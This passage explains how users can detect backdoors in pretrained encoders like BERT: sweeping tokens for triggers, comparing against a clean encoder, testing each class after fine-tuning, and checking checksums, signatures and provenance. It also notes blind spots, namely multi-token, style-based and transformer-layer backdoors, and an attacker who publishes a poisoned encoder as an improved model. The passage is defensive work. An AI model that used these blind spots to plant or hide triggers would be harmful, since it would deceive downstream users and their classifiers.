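The best time to look for a backdoor is before fine-tuning, while the target vectors are still intact. Wei's and Zhao's teams have both published their code. A user without this code can insert each of BERT's 30,000 tokens into 20 varied sentences and look for tokens that make the outputs nearly identical. This takes 600,000 short runs of the encoder and misses triggers made of several tokens.

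If a word looks suspicious, the user can repeat the test on a clean encoder of the same type. If the word barely changes the clean encoder's outputs, that is strong evidence of a backdoor in the suspect encoder. Discarding the suspect encoder is usually more sensible than repairing it, since a repair takes more work and its success is harder to verify.

After fine-tuning, the user can insert suspicious words into held-out texts from every class, first once and then several times per text, and record which classes the classifier predicts. The user can also check accuracy separately for each class. If these tests find nothing, a simple word trigger is less likely, but a trigger based on style or sentence structure remains possible.

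The user can also check where the file came from. A checksum is a short string that a program calculates from a file's contents. With a secure method such as SHA-256, a match with the original publisher's checksum means the user almost certainly has the same file. This check detects files that were damaged or replaced in transit. It cannot detect a backdoor that was already in the original, and an attacker who runs the download page can publish a correct checksum for a poisoned file.

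Checksums are also little help in detecting backdoors in modified encoders. Wei and colleagues describe an attacker who publishes an encoder and claims to have optimised it for spam detection. Its checksum would differ from the original BERT's, but so would the checksum of any legitimately improved version. Comparing the two encoders' input embeddings could reveal a single altered word vector, but not a backdoor in the transformer layers.

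Provenance is the record of who made a model, from what data and how. A digital signature can tie a file to a particular publisher, which makes impersonation harder and gives users someone to hold responsible. But it can't rule out a dishonest publisher, a stolen signing key or poisoned text in the training data. When a model is available from both its original developers and an unknown account, the developers' copy is safer, because the account's owner could also have altered the weights.
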